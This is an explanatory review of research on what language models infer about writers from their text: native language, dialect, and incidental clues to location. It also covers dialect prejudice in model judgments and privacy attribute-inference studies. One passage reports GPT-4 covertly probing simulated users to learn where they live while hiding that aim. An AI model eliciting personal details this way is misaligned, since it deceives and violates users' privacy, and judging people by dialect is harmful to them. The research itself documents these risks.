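Exam candidates write under time pressure, without help, and make many mistakes, so a model trained on their essays may do worse on other writing. Nicholls and Alperin tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the TOEFL11 exam essays and running it on Reddit comments, joined into documents of about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 words). The model assigned 78.7% of the documents to the correct one of six groups, compared with 46.3% before fine-tuning and 16.7% for random guessing. On the TOEFL11 essays, it scored 90.0% with eleven languages to choose from, so it lost some of its skill on Reddit but kept most of it.

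Topics may have helped a little. The comments came from forums about Europe, where Turkish users often discussed Islam and Germans discussed refugees, and masking names doesn't hide these topics.

Nearly all these tests include only people who learned English as a second language, but chatbots also have users who are native speakers. When Nicholls and Alperin asked Llama 3.1 8B whether Reddit users were native speakers, it was right 50.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. After fine-tuning on Reddit data, it was right 98.7% of the time. So 900 words of text clearly contain enough evidence, but this small model did not use it when prompted without fine-tuning.

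The first language of professional writers is harder to identify. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) used abstracts of computational linguistics papers, which most authors polish carefully and many have had reviewed. The writers fell into eight groups, including American and British English, so blind guessing would score 12.5%. With only a few examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 37.8% on papers from 2015 or earlier and 14.5% on papers from 2023 to 2025. After fine-tuning on other abstracts, it scored 72.8% on the older papers and 63.3% on the newer ones.

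Message length is a bigger obstacle in chat. GPT-4's accuracy on TOEFL11 rose with text length up to about 1,250 characters, or 240 words, and the GPT models often refused to guess from fewer than 100 characters. On Reddit, accuracy kept improving up to about 900 words. In the 2026 tests of Llama 3.1, much of the gain came between 50 words, the shortest length tried, and 150. Nisha's message about her hydro bill has 26 words. A long conversation would provide more text, but none of these studies used messages to a chatbot.

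### What AI editing removes

Many people now have a chatbot correct their English. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) edited 450 Write & Improve essays to different degrees and had GPT-4o guess the writer's first language from each version, choosing from nine languages and "other".

| Version of the essay | Accuracy (%) |
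|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 |
| Minimal corrections by human experts | 85.1 |
| Minimal corrections by software | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini corrects the grammar | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites the text | 28.7 |

Correcting only the errors removed little of the evidence of a writer's first language. One Hindi speaker wrote that learners "searches the way how to learn english". The minimal correction, "searches for the way to learn English", is grammatical but still sounds slightly foreign. When asked to fix the grammar, GPT-4o-mini went beyond its instructions and made the sentence sound natural. The full rewrite dropped the phrase altogether. GPT-4o guessed Hindi for every version of the essay except the full rewrite, for which it guessed Chinese.

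The remaining guesses were skewed toward particular languages. GPT-4o tended to default to Spanish, and it still correctly labeled 48% of Spanish speakers after the rewrite, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus tended to default to Chinese. Recall for a model's default language can therefore be fairly high even when many of the people assigned to it belong to other groups.

Utami and Sasano found a similar drop when GPT-4o rewrote research abstracts. These are the results of the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on papers from 2023 to 2025, in percent, before and after rewriting:

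| Group | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88 | 86 | 89 | 55 |
| French | 81 | 60 | 60 | 13 |
| Italian | 78 | 64 | 72 | 29 |
| German | 63 | 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Japanese | 100 | 30 | 75 | 21 |
| Korean | 46 | 98 | 27 | 89 |
| American English | 47 | 80 | 38 | 73 |
| British English | 74 | 28 | 43 | 5 |

The classifier missed most Japanese writers and labeled too many others as Korean. Before the abstracts were rewritten, it identified only 15 of the 50 by Japanese writers, though it never labeled anyone else's abstract as Japanese. It identified 49 of the 50 by Korean writers, but also labeled about 57 of the other 350 abstracts as Korean.

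It is less clear that AI has already had this effect on published papers. Accuracy fell from 72.8% for papers up to 2015 to 65.0% for 2016–2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. The further drop to 63.3% for 2023–2025 is small enough to be chance. Utami and Sasano suspect that better machine translation caused the earlier decline, but topics and authors also changed over those years. Chinese stayed as easy to detect, perhaps because Chinese researchers use different writing tools, though Utami and Sasano have no direct evidence of that.

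AI editing makes writing more uniform in general. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, studied more than 880,000 texts. It found that the variance in writing complexity declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT came out. The paper's most quoted figure, a 21–50% reduction in that variance, comes from a much smaller experiment in which three language models rewrote 2,000 older texts. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by about 23%.

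Sourati and colleagues tested traits other than first language, training classifiers on original texts and applying them to rewritten ones. The F1 score for party affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, against a random baseline of 0.49. For gender it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, with a baseline of about 0.50, and for age group from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the baseline of 0.24. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the loss. Rewriting also made Republicans look like Democrats more often than the reverse.

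This matters more for emails and papers than for chat, because people have less reason to polish a question for a chatbot. Judging by the results for minimal corrections, a spelling checker would remove only a little of the trace of the writer's first language.

### Why first language is a poor stand-in for nationality

Even a model that recognized every writer's first language would often get their nationality wrong. Many people write to chatbots in their first language, so the model doesn't need to infer it from their English, but inferring their nationality from that language is no easier.

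Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries and has roughly 500 million native speakers, of whom about a quarter are Mexican and about 4% are Chilean. If they all used a chatbot equally often, a model that labeled every Spanish speaker Chilean would identify nearly all the Chileans, but its precision would be about 4%. A model that labeled them all Mexican would be right about a quarter of the time.

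Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries. Moroccans and Iraqis speak very different dialects at home, which may well leave different traces in their English. TOEFL11 labels both simply as Arabic speakers, so results on it can't show whether a model could tell them apart. Traces of another language might sometimes help narrow down the country. One Arabic speaker in Zhang and Salle's test wrote "medecin" for "medicine", which GPT-4 attributed to Arabic phonetics. But *médecin* is French for "doctor", and many people in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Lebanon learn French at school.

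Native speakers of Chinese include citizens of Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia as well as China, and millions of people whose families emigrated long ago. Tens of millions of Chinese citizens, including most Tibetans and Uyghurs, grow up with a different first language, so a model that identified Chinese citizens by their first language would miss them.

First language can't distinguish an American from an Australian when both are native English speakers, so a model has to rely on differences in dialect. Models can also mistake learned English for native English. When Zhang and Salle let the models name any language, GPT-3.5 answered English for 53 of the 100 Hindi speakers and 44 of the 100 Telugu speakers, probably because many Indians learn English early and use it every day.

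Some of the studies infer first language from country. Nicholls and Alperin took Reddit users' first languages from the countries in their flair, so a Catalan speaker from Barcelona would count as a Spanish speaker. They accepted either Hindi or Telugu as correct for any Indian user. Utami and Sasano inferred each writer's country from their name and workplace, then assigned the country's main language. High scores on these labels partly measure how well a model guesses country, among people whose country and language usually match. Nisha is British and grew up speaking Gujarati, so hers don't match, and none of these tests includes Gujarati.

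Japanese comes closest to identifying a writer's nationality, because nearly all its native speakers are Japanese citizens. But Utami and Sasano's classifier failed to detect it in 35 of 50 recent abstracts.

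## What does dialect reveal, and how do models respond to it?

Dialect can distinguish people who share a first language, and it strongly affects how language models respond. Models judge people who write in African American English more harshly than people who say the same thing in standard American English, even when race isn't mentioned. They are less good at naming a dialect, and in a 2026 test with nine national varieties of English, the best models were right about 70% of the time. Neither result measures how well a model can identify Black Americans or Nigerians, because many members of a group don't write in its dialect and some people outside the group do.

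### Dialect in writing

African American English has its own grammatical rules. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, give the example of a tweet that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The "be" means that this happens regularly, which "I am so happy" doesn't convey. They also studied these features:

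- "finna" for something about to happen, as in "I'm finna leave"
- no "is" or "are", as in "they late"
- "ain't" in place of other negatives, as in "she ain't call"
- no third-person ending on verbs, as in "he walk"

Few of these dialect features are exclusive to Black Americans. Many White Southerners say "ain't", some Irish people say "I do be", and "finna" has spread through social media.

National varieties differ in vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) collected such differences with the help of native speakers. Many Indians call the trunk of a car the "dickey", and an Irish family may call its linen cupboard the "hot press". Informal Nigerian English often drops articles and adds plurals to nouns such as "equipment". A missing article could therefore come from a Nigerian or from a Russian who learned English at school. Spelling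 is even less specific. "Colour" suggests that a writer isn't American, but it fits Britain, Australia, India and Nigeria equally well. Canadians usually combine "colour" with "organize", but so do some British publishers.

### Matched guise probing

In the 1960s, psychologists studied attitudes to speech by recording bilingual people reading the same passage in two languages. Listeners thought they were hearing different people and rated each one's character. Sociolinguists call this the matched guise technique. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models as matched guise probing, which has four steps:

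1. Pair each text in African American English with a standard version that means the same. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets and their translations.
2. Put each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "..." tends to be
3. Record how probable the model finds each of a list of next words, such as "lazy" or "brilliant".
4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions and average over all the pairs.

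The score for a word is:

score(word) = average over pairs of log [P(word | African American English version) / P(word | standard version)]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after one tweet in African American English and 0.1% after its translation into standard English. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A positive average across tweets means the model associates the word more with African American English than with standard English, and a negative average means the reverse. The prompt never mentions race and the two versions have the same meaning, so a consistent difference must come from the dialect.

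People who write in a dialect also tend to write about different topics. Hofmann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety, and the results were similar.

### Jobs, verdicts and feedback training

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the adjectives it favored most were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it tweets in African American English without mentioning race, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". They call less favorable judgments triggered by dialect alone "dialect prejudice". Across the models, the adjectives triggered by dialect most closely matched the stereotypes that American students reported about African Americans in 1933, and were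 even more negative.

The models also matched speakers to occupations. They associated African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Singer and comedian also ranked high. More prestigious jobs tended to have weaker associations with the dialect, but prestige accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between jobs.

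In a hypothetical trial, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In a second experiment, the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. The experiments are good evidence that dialect alone can change a model's decision, although no court decides cases this way and several of the models were already old.

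Hofmann and colleagues then looked at human feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans as a named group improved from −0.22 to 1.05, while those for speakers of the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Feedback training seems to have removed the prejudice that raters could easily see and left the rest, though this is only one pair of models and other changes between them may have contributed. In a comparison of model sizes, larger models understood African American English better and were less prejudiced about African Americans when the prompt named them, but were more prejudiced about the dialect.

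### Newer models and other dialects

The bias has persisted in much more capable models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often the models answered yes for the African American English versions.

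| Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined? | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg argues that nothing in the language justifies these gaps. That is less clear for professional tone, because many people use the phrase to mean standard English, and a model may be following that convention. The gap in hireability is harder to justify, since the introductions had identical content. The same models slightly favored applicants with Black names. Törnberg didn't include informal standard English for comparison, so part of each gap may be a reaction to informality rather than to dialect.

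Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested whether language models stereotype people who write in German dialects. They paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, with standard German translations. They presented each pair to ten models as the work of two writers and asked, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice in more than 95% of the decisions about education.

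To see whether the models were just reacting to apparent mistakes, Bui and colleagues distorted about half the words in the standard texts. In a related test, where the models assigned adjectives to the writers, they also gave negative adjectives to writers of the distorted texts, but usually gave more to writers of the dialect texts. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but the models often assigned them unfriendly adjectives.

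Larger models didn't show less bias against dialect writing in German either. Bui and colleagues compared the larger and smaller models of each family on every trait in the decision task. In all 22 comparisons with a significant difference, the larger model was more biased.

Models also seem to judge dialect speakers more harshly when they see both dialects together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. The gaps between dialects grew when the models rated both versions of a tweet in one prompt, although less consistently across other versions of Llama. Bui and colleagues always presented two writers at once, so their scores may overstate a model's bias against a dialect speaker it assesses alone.

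### Naming the dialect or the group

Hofmann and colleagues found that models were positive about African Americans when the group was named, but naming a dialect increases bias. Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when the prompt said which tweet was in African American English. In the German decision task, naming the dialect produced more bias than showing a sample of it in 88% of the comparisons with a significant difference. One plausible explanation is that developers have trained models not to disparage Black people but have paid little attention to phrases such as "writes in Bavarian dialect".

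*Dialect vs Demographics* compares dialect with a stated identity more directly. In its experiment, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B were given 2,219 sentences to complete on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man. Others stated no identity but gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. Stating that the user was Black made the models refuse more often, while the dialect instructions reduced refusals to almost zero. The answers to dialect prompts were closer to the sentences' original Wikipedia text but more negative, especially about politics and religion.

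Having only one instruction per dialect weakens the comparison. The African American English instruction begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the plain standard instruction doesn't ask for help, so the models may have reacted to the friendly request as well as the dialect. Still, dialect and self-identification had opposite effects on refusals, which is a reason not to treat dialect as a weaker form of self-identification.

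Another difficulty is that standard American English and African American English differ in both prestige and the race they suggest. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how the computer scientists Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to separate the two. They wrote 260 sets of sentences in those two varieties as well as Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Black speaker, but Pidgin has much less prestige. Ten open-weight models judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate, and associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

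Ordinary tests of a model's output can catch covert dialect bias. In Törnberg's study, models showed large gaps in plain yes-or-no answers. Abdullah, quoted in Smith's *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), is therefore too pessimistic in saying that such tests will miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words.

Dialect also affects how well a chatbot helps its users. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models mostly replied in standard English, and native speakers of the other varieties found stereotypes and other problems in the replies. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects, and that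 typos widened the gap. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba found that GPT-4 rated Nigerian English news texts as less professional and edited out their Nigerian features, though the study had only four text samples.

Models that process speech can also react to accent. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than Americans and Britons for reading out identical words.

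### Can models name the variety?

These experiments all measure how a model treats a text, but Oh and colleagues tested whether models could identify which variety of English a text was in. They wrote conversations in American English, converted them into Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English, and asked 17 models to choose among the nine varieties.

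Claude Opus 4.1 was right about 70% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B about a third of the time. Random guessing would score between 22% and 31%, depending on the length of the conversation. This is well above one in nine because many short conversations would be normal in several countries, and Oh and colleagues accepted any of those countries as correct. Always answering "British" would score 37% on the shortest conversations, higher than some of the small models scored.

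Canadian English was the hardest for the large models:

| Model | Correctly labeled Canadian (%) | Labeled American (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 69 |

The models also tended to label Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. So an answer of "American" or "British" is weak evidence of the writer's dialect, because models also use these labels when uncertain.

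Part of the problem is that the models haven't learned the varieties well. When Oh and colleagues had models convert text to Canadian English, they often changed "organize" to "organise", a spelling most Canadians don't use. After further training on other conversations from the same collection, Qwen3-8B improved from 34% to 93% on the shortest conversations. But the same rules generated both the training and test conversations, so the model may have learned those rules more than it learned how people write.

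Real language gave a lower score. Oh and colleagues tested the same model on transcribed conversations from five countries and on American letters. They removed passages that mentioned places or currencies, as well as passages with no dialect features. The model still chose among nine varieties, and its accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Variety | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
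| Indian | 44.1 | 89.7 |
| American | 62.5 | 76.6 |
| Philippine | 57.3 | 70.6 |
| Nigerian | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| Irish | 31.2 | 29.2 |
| Australian | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| Average | 38.9 | 58.3 |

After training, the model labeled 59% of the Irish conversations as Scottish, often because they contained "wee", which people say in both countries. It labeled 49% of the Australian ones as British. Average accuracy rose to 72.7% when Oh and colleagues removed the British, Canadian and Scottish options, which were never the right answer. As with names, accuracy depends heavily on which neighboring groups a test includes.

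Other classifiers also have trouble telling British from Australian English. In *DiaLLM* (2026), a classifier trained to recognize national varieties of English labeled more than 80% of models' British English responses as Australian.

Real chats would probably be harder for models than the main test. Oh and colleagues built each conversation around a word or spelling that differs between countries, and they wrote the chatbot's replies in the user's variety of English. A real user's messages may contain no such word, and the replies are usually in standard English. But real users also mention places and prices, which could make the task easier, and Oh and colleagues deliberately kept these the same across varieties. Newer models may do better, since larger models and those that reasoned before answering scored higher, although the gains from size leveled off among the largest.

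### From a dialect to a group

A model's prejudice can be statistically clear and still reveal almost nothing about an individual. Someone who saw only the verdicts from Hofmann and colleagues' trials, and guessed that every convicted defendant wrote in African American English and every acquitted one in standard English, would be right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Guesses about dialect based on the models' answers to Törnberg's question about professional tone would be right 89% of the time on average. But Törnberg wrote the texts to contain many features of African American English, and Hofmann and colleagues' paired tweets came from a collection chosen for 99.9% confidence that they were in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found weaker stereotypes in texts with fewer features, so a message with a single "ain't" would reveal less.

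A model can also show prejudice without identifying which group a writer belongs to. The seven German dialects produced very similar results, which could happen if a model detected only that a text was in some dialect. Bui and colleagues think that models do link a text to a specific dialect, but they haven't settled the question. There is stronger evidence that models make a specific link for African American English. Hofmann and colleagues ruled out a general bias against dialects, and the adjectives and jobs matched old stereotypes specifically about Black Americans. This suggests that the models associate the dialect with the group, but the results don't provide a recall or false positive rate.

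A model that passes a test for prejudice may still be able to infer who is writing. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, which reduced the bias on some traits, but this training did not require the models to lose their ability to recognize the dialect.

Even a model that recognized a dialect perfectly would miss the many group members who don't write in it. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 American users, of whom 130 are Black, and that 30% of the Black users and 3% of the others write to it in recognizable African American English. These two percentages are invented, and none of the studies above measured them. A model that labeled every user of the dialect as Black would find 39 of the 130 Black users and wrongly include 26 other people, giving it a recall of 30% and a precision of 60%. If it noticed the dialect in only 70% of the people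 who used it, recall would fall to 21%.

The true share of Black users who write this way could be higher or lower, and it probably varies with the task. Many people write differently at work than they speak with friends, so someone who uses a dialect in text messages may not use it when asking about a tax form.

The title of Abdullah and Orji's paper comes from a test in the Book of Judges. The Gileadites made everyone who wanted to cross the Jordan say "shibboleth", and they killed those who said "sibboleth", which was how their enemies, the Ephraimites, pronounced it. The guards could make every traveler say the word and were looking for one group whose pronunciation they knew, whereas chatbot users choose their own words and come from many groups with overlapping dialects.

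Another problem with national varieties is that people keep their way of writing when they move. A model choosing among Oh and colleagues' nine varieties might label Nisha's English British, but it couldn't label it Kenyan, which isn't one of the nine, even if it detected some trace of her childhood in Nairobi.

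## How much do places, habits and other incidental details give away?

The bills, roads and snacks that people mention in passing mostly reveal where they live now. An electricity bill from Toronto suggests that Nisha lives there, even if her English sounds British. Language models interpret such clues well when a text contains them. In 2023, GPT-4's first guess at where a Reddit user lived was right 86% of the time, on profiles where a human could also work it out. But most short messages contain no such clues, and many people aren't citizens of the country they live in.

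### From a roundabout to Qatar

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, illustrate this kind of inference with a message about an ordinary day. The writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, found the Mall crowded "before Maghrib", and "paid 28 for karak and snacks". The writer also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The researchers conclude that this person lives in Qatar, for these reasons:

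- Roundabouts and malls are common landmarks in the Gulf.
- The Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha, the capital of Qatar.
- Karak, a strong milky tea, is typical of the Gulf and of Qatar in particular.
- A price of 28 makes sense in Qatari riyals.

The price narrows down the country more than it seems to. Twenty-eight riyals is just under $8, but 28 Kuwaiti or Bahraini dinars would be more than $70, which rules out those countries. The price doesn't rule out the United Arab Emirates, where the currency is worth almost the same as the riyal and the city of Sharjah also has industrial areas. Qatar fits all the clues, though no single clue is enough to identify it.

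Makhlouf and colleagues also infer that the writer is probably Muslim, because Maghrib is the sunset prayer, and probably about 28 to 33 years old. Their guess that the writer is male is much weaker, since it assumes that men buy more karak at the roadside.

None of this establishes the writer's nationality. Roughly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, and this writer may well be one of them. The 2010 opening ceremony was on a Friday, when schools in Qatar are closed, so someone who watched it after school probably grew up elsewhere. (If the message is invented, the date may just be a slip.)

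Habits can reveal more about a user's origins than places do. Suppose Nisha asks for a lentil recipe without onion, garlic or potato. Many Jains avoid all three, so a model might guess her religion correctly. But people with irritable bowel syndrome often avoid onion and garlic too, and Toronto, for example, has far more of them than Jains.

### Five hundred Reddit users

Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to three guesses at each of eight attributes. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and the right answer was among its guesses 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, got 51%, and the largest got 66%.

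| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7 |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5 |
| Location | 232 | 86.2 |
| Age | 120 | 78.3 |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6 |
| Education | 115 | 67.8 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5 |

The researchers labeled the profiles themselves, which took two people a week. They left out of the test any label they weren't at least "quite certain" of. They also graded how hard each attribute was to infer, from 1 to 5, and published invented examples that resemble the real comments:

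1. The text more or less states the answer, as when someone mentions having a master's degree.
2. The answer takes one easy step. A commuter near Stanley Park in "the western capital of canada" lives in Vancouver.
3. The reader has to reason from several hints, such as Singaporean slang in a complaint about seats on public transport.
4. Most people would have to look something up. This could be the Vancouver comment again, without the mention of Canada.
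5. The reader needs both a search and some reasoning. One writer's mother used to push them around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum, so they live in Athens.

GPT-4 generally did worse on harder examples, but it did better on level 4 examples than on level 3 ones. Level 4 examples often depend on a fact that a person would have to look up, such as where a local drink comes from, and GPT-4 can supply many of these facts without a search.

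These scores are good evidence that GPT-4 could interpret the clues, but they overstate how often it could tell where an ordinary user lives or was born. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums they expected to be revealing, many of them named after a city or country. Some of the clues were also direct. Of the 251 locations they labeled, 73 were at level 1, as were 20 of the 50 birthplaces.

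GPT-4 was right about the location of 200 people. That is 86% of the 232 whose location the researchers could infer with confidence, but only 38% of all 520 people. It was right about the place of birth of 38 people, or 7% of the total. It may also have been right about some of the people whose details the researchers couldn't infer with confidence, but nobody could check those guesses.

The scoring didn't count "Canada" as a correct answer for someone in Vancouver, so GPT-4's accuracy on country alone would have been higher than 86%.

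People seem to reveal where they live much more often than where they come from. Staab and colleagues found five times as many locations as birthplaces. A much smaller study, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki, 2026), found a difference in the same direction. Seki had 15 Japanese ChatGPT subscribers ask GPT-5.2 to profile them from their conversations, with "Not applicable" allowed as an answer. The model made no guess at current residence for three of them and at place of origin for seven.

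### Newer tests

GPT-4 was 76% accurate overall on SynthPAI, the collection of invented users from *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. It was 80% accurate for location and 88% for place of birth. Like the Reddit study, this test scores only attributes that a human reader could infer, so it has the same main bias.

Later scores on SynthPAI depend heavily on how answers are marked. GPT-4o scored 70.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.5% in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported 88.7% for GPT-4o with the same kind of simple prompt, but it used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted a correct but broader place, such as the right country for a city. In that test, accuracy on place of birth ranged from 92% to 100%, depending on the method. The lenient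 figures are more relevant to nationality, where the city doesn't matter.

Both models are now old, and current ones may do better. Small open-weight models were further behind. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a home computer, got 54.5% in the test by Yan and colleagues. Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters on another set of invented texts. Bigger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family, but size did not reliably predict accuracy across families. Llama 2 13B did worse than several smaller models.

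The eight attributes in these tests don't include ethnicity. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had reported their race in a survey, but it tested how three models recommended posts, not whether they could guess who wrote them. Choosing from the text alone, all three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. For two of them, the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for features such as topic, length and tone, so those two may have been reacting to those features rather than to any sign of race.

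Models that browse the web can find more information about a user. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3 only the X handles of 1,384 survey participants. The models looked up the accounts and guessed gender more accurately than age, social class or politics. The study didn't cover nationality.

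Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 dummy accounts, of which X suspended 21. The models guessed even for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a picture, and were about as accurate on gender and politics as for the live ones. So a model that appears to have read someone's posts may just be guessing from their name. A model running offline on someone's own computer couldn't look up an account.

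Agarwalla and Sayer's simple classifiers, at the other extreme, distinguished Americans from everyone else only somewhat better than a naive guess. Across all the attributes tested, the classifiers did best in forums such as r/BasicIncome, where people describe their finances and circumstances. But the researchers had already picked the most promising combinations of forum and attribute, and "not American" covers nearly two hundred nationalities.

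### How much text does a model need?

More text helps mainly because it is more likely to include a revealing detail. Khan and colleagues built a tool that traces each guess back to the posts behind it. On SynthPAI, GPT-4o inferred 58.2% of the attributes from those posts alone, compared with 4.9% from the same number of random posts by the same people. In real Reddit histories, which averaged 450 comments per person, the tool typically traced a guess about age or sex to around 3% of the comments.

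The labels in SynthPAI give an idea of how rarely one short text is enough. Half of its comments are no longer than 69 characters, about the length of a brief question to a chatbot. Human checkers found that a given attribute could be inferred from a given comment only 7.6% of the time. If every comment had that same chance of revealing where its writer lives, the chance that at least one of *n* comments did so would be:

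P(at least one clue) = 1 − (1 − 0.076)ⁿ

That gives about 8% for one comment, 55% for ten and 91% for thirty. Real people are less regular, since some mention their city every day and others never do. Accuracy should therefore rise quickly at first and then level off, as it did when Zaman and Garimella tested donated ChatGPT histories. Accuracy for country was 59% with the first 5% of a history, 75% with the first quarter and about 80% with most of it.

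When a short text contains a clue to an attribute, models usually infer the attribute correctly. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 525 invented replies, each containing a clue to one attribute. It was right 73.7% of the time overall, 94.7% on the easiest replies and 64.7% on the hardest. In the CAPRI dialogues, which were written to contain cues to the user's identity, accuracy was about 80% with a single cue.

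Multiplying 7.6% by 73.7% suggests that GPT-4 could correctly infer a given attribute from about 6% of single short comments. This estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of invented texts and leaves out lucky guesses. SynthPAI also instructed its writers to make their comments strongly reflect their profiles, which most people don't do when they ask for help with routine tasks.

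The subject of a question probably matters more than its length. A question about visas, school holidays or tax is almost certain to reveal something about the user's nationality, while a request to sort a list in Python may reveal nothing.

A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 chat with simulated users and try to find out where they lived without making this aim obvious. It correctly inferred where the user lived in 60% of the conversations, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal it. GPT-4 also played the users, and real people might be more or less guarded.

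### Does removing the details help?

Deleting place names only partly hides a user's location. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that masks names, places, dates and numbers. Such a tool can remove the word "Melbourne" but misses indirect cues, such as a mention of the hook turn, a driving maneuver associated with the city. After masking, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the five attributes that the tool was supposed to hide, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest examples, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest.

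People aren't much better at hiding these clues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short SynthPAI comments and asked which attributes a model could infer from them. Participants recognized 67% of the comments that revealed a location but only 21% of those that revealed an occupation. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite each comment to hide it, but only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the same comments. Among the comments where it found something to change, a privacy tool called Rescriber succeeded with 24% when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer.

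One comment was about the ghost of an executed monarch in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" and left the rest unchanged, and a model could still infer Munich. The model could no longer do so after a participant changed the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man, and removed the description of the halls as ornate.

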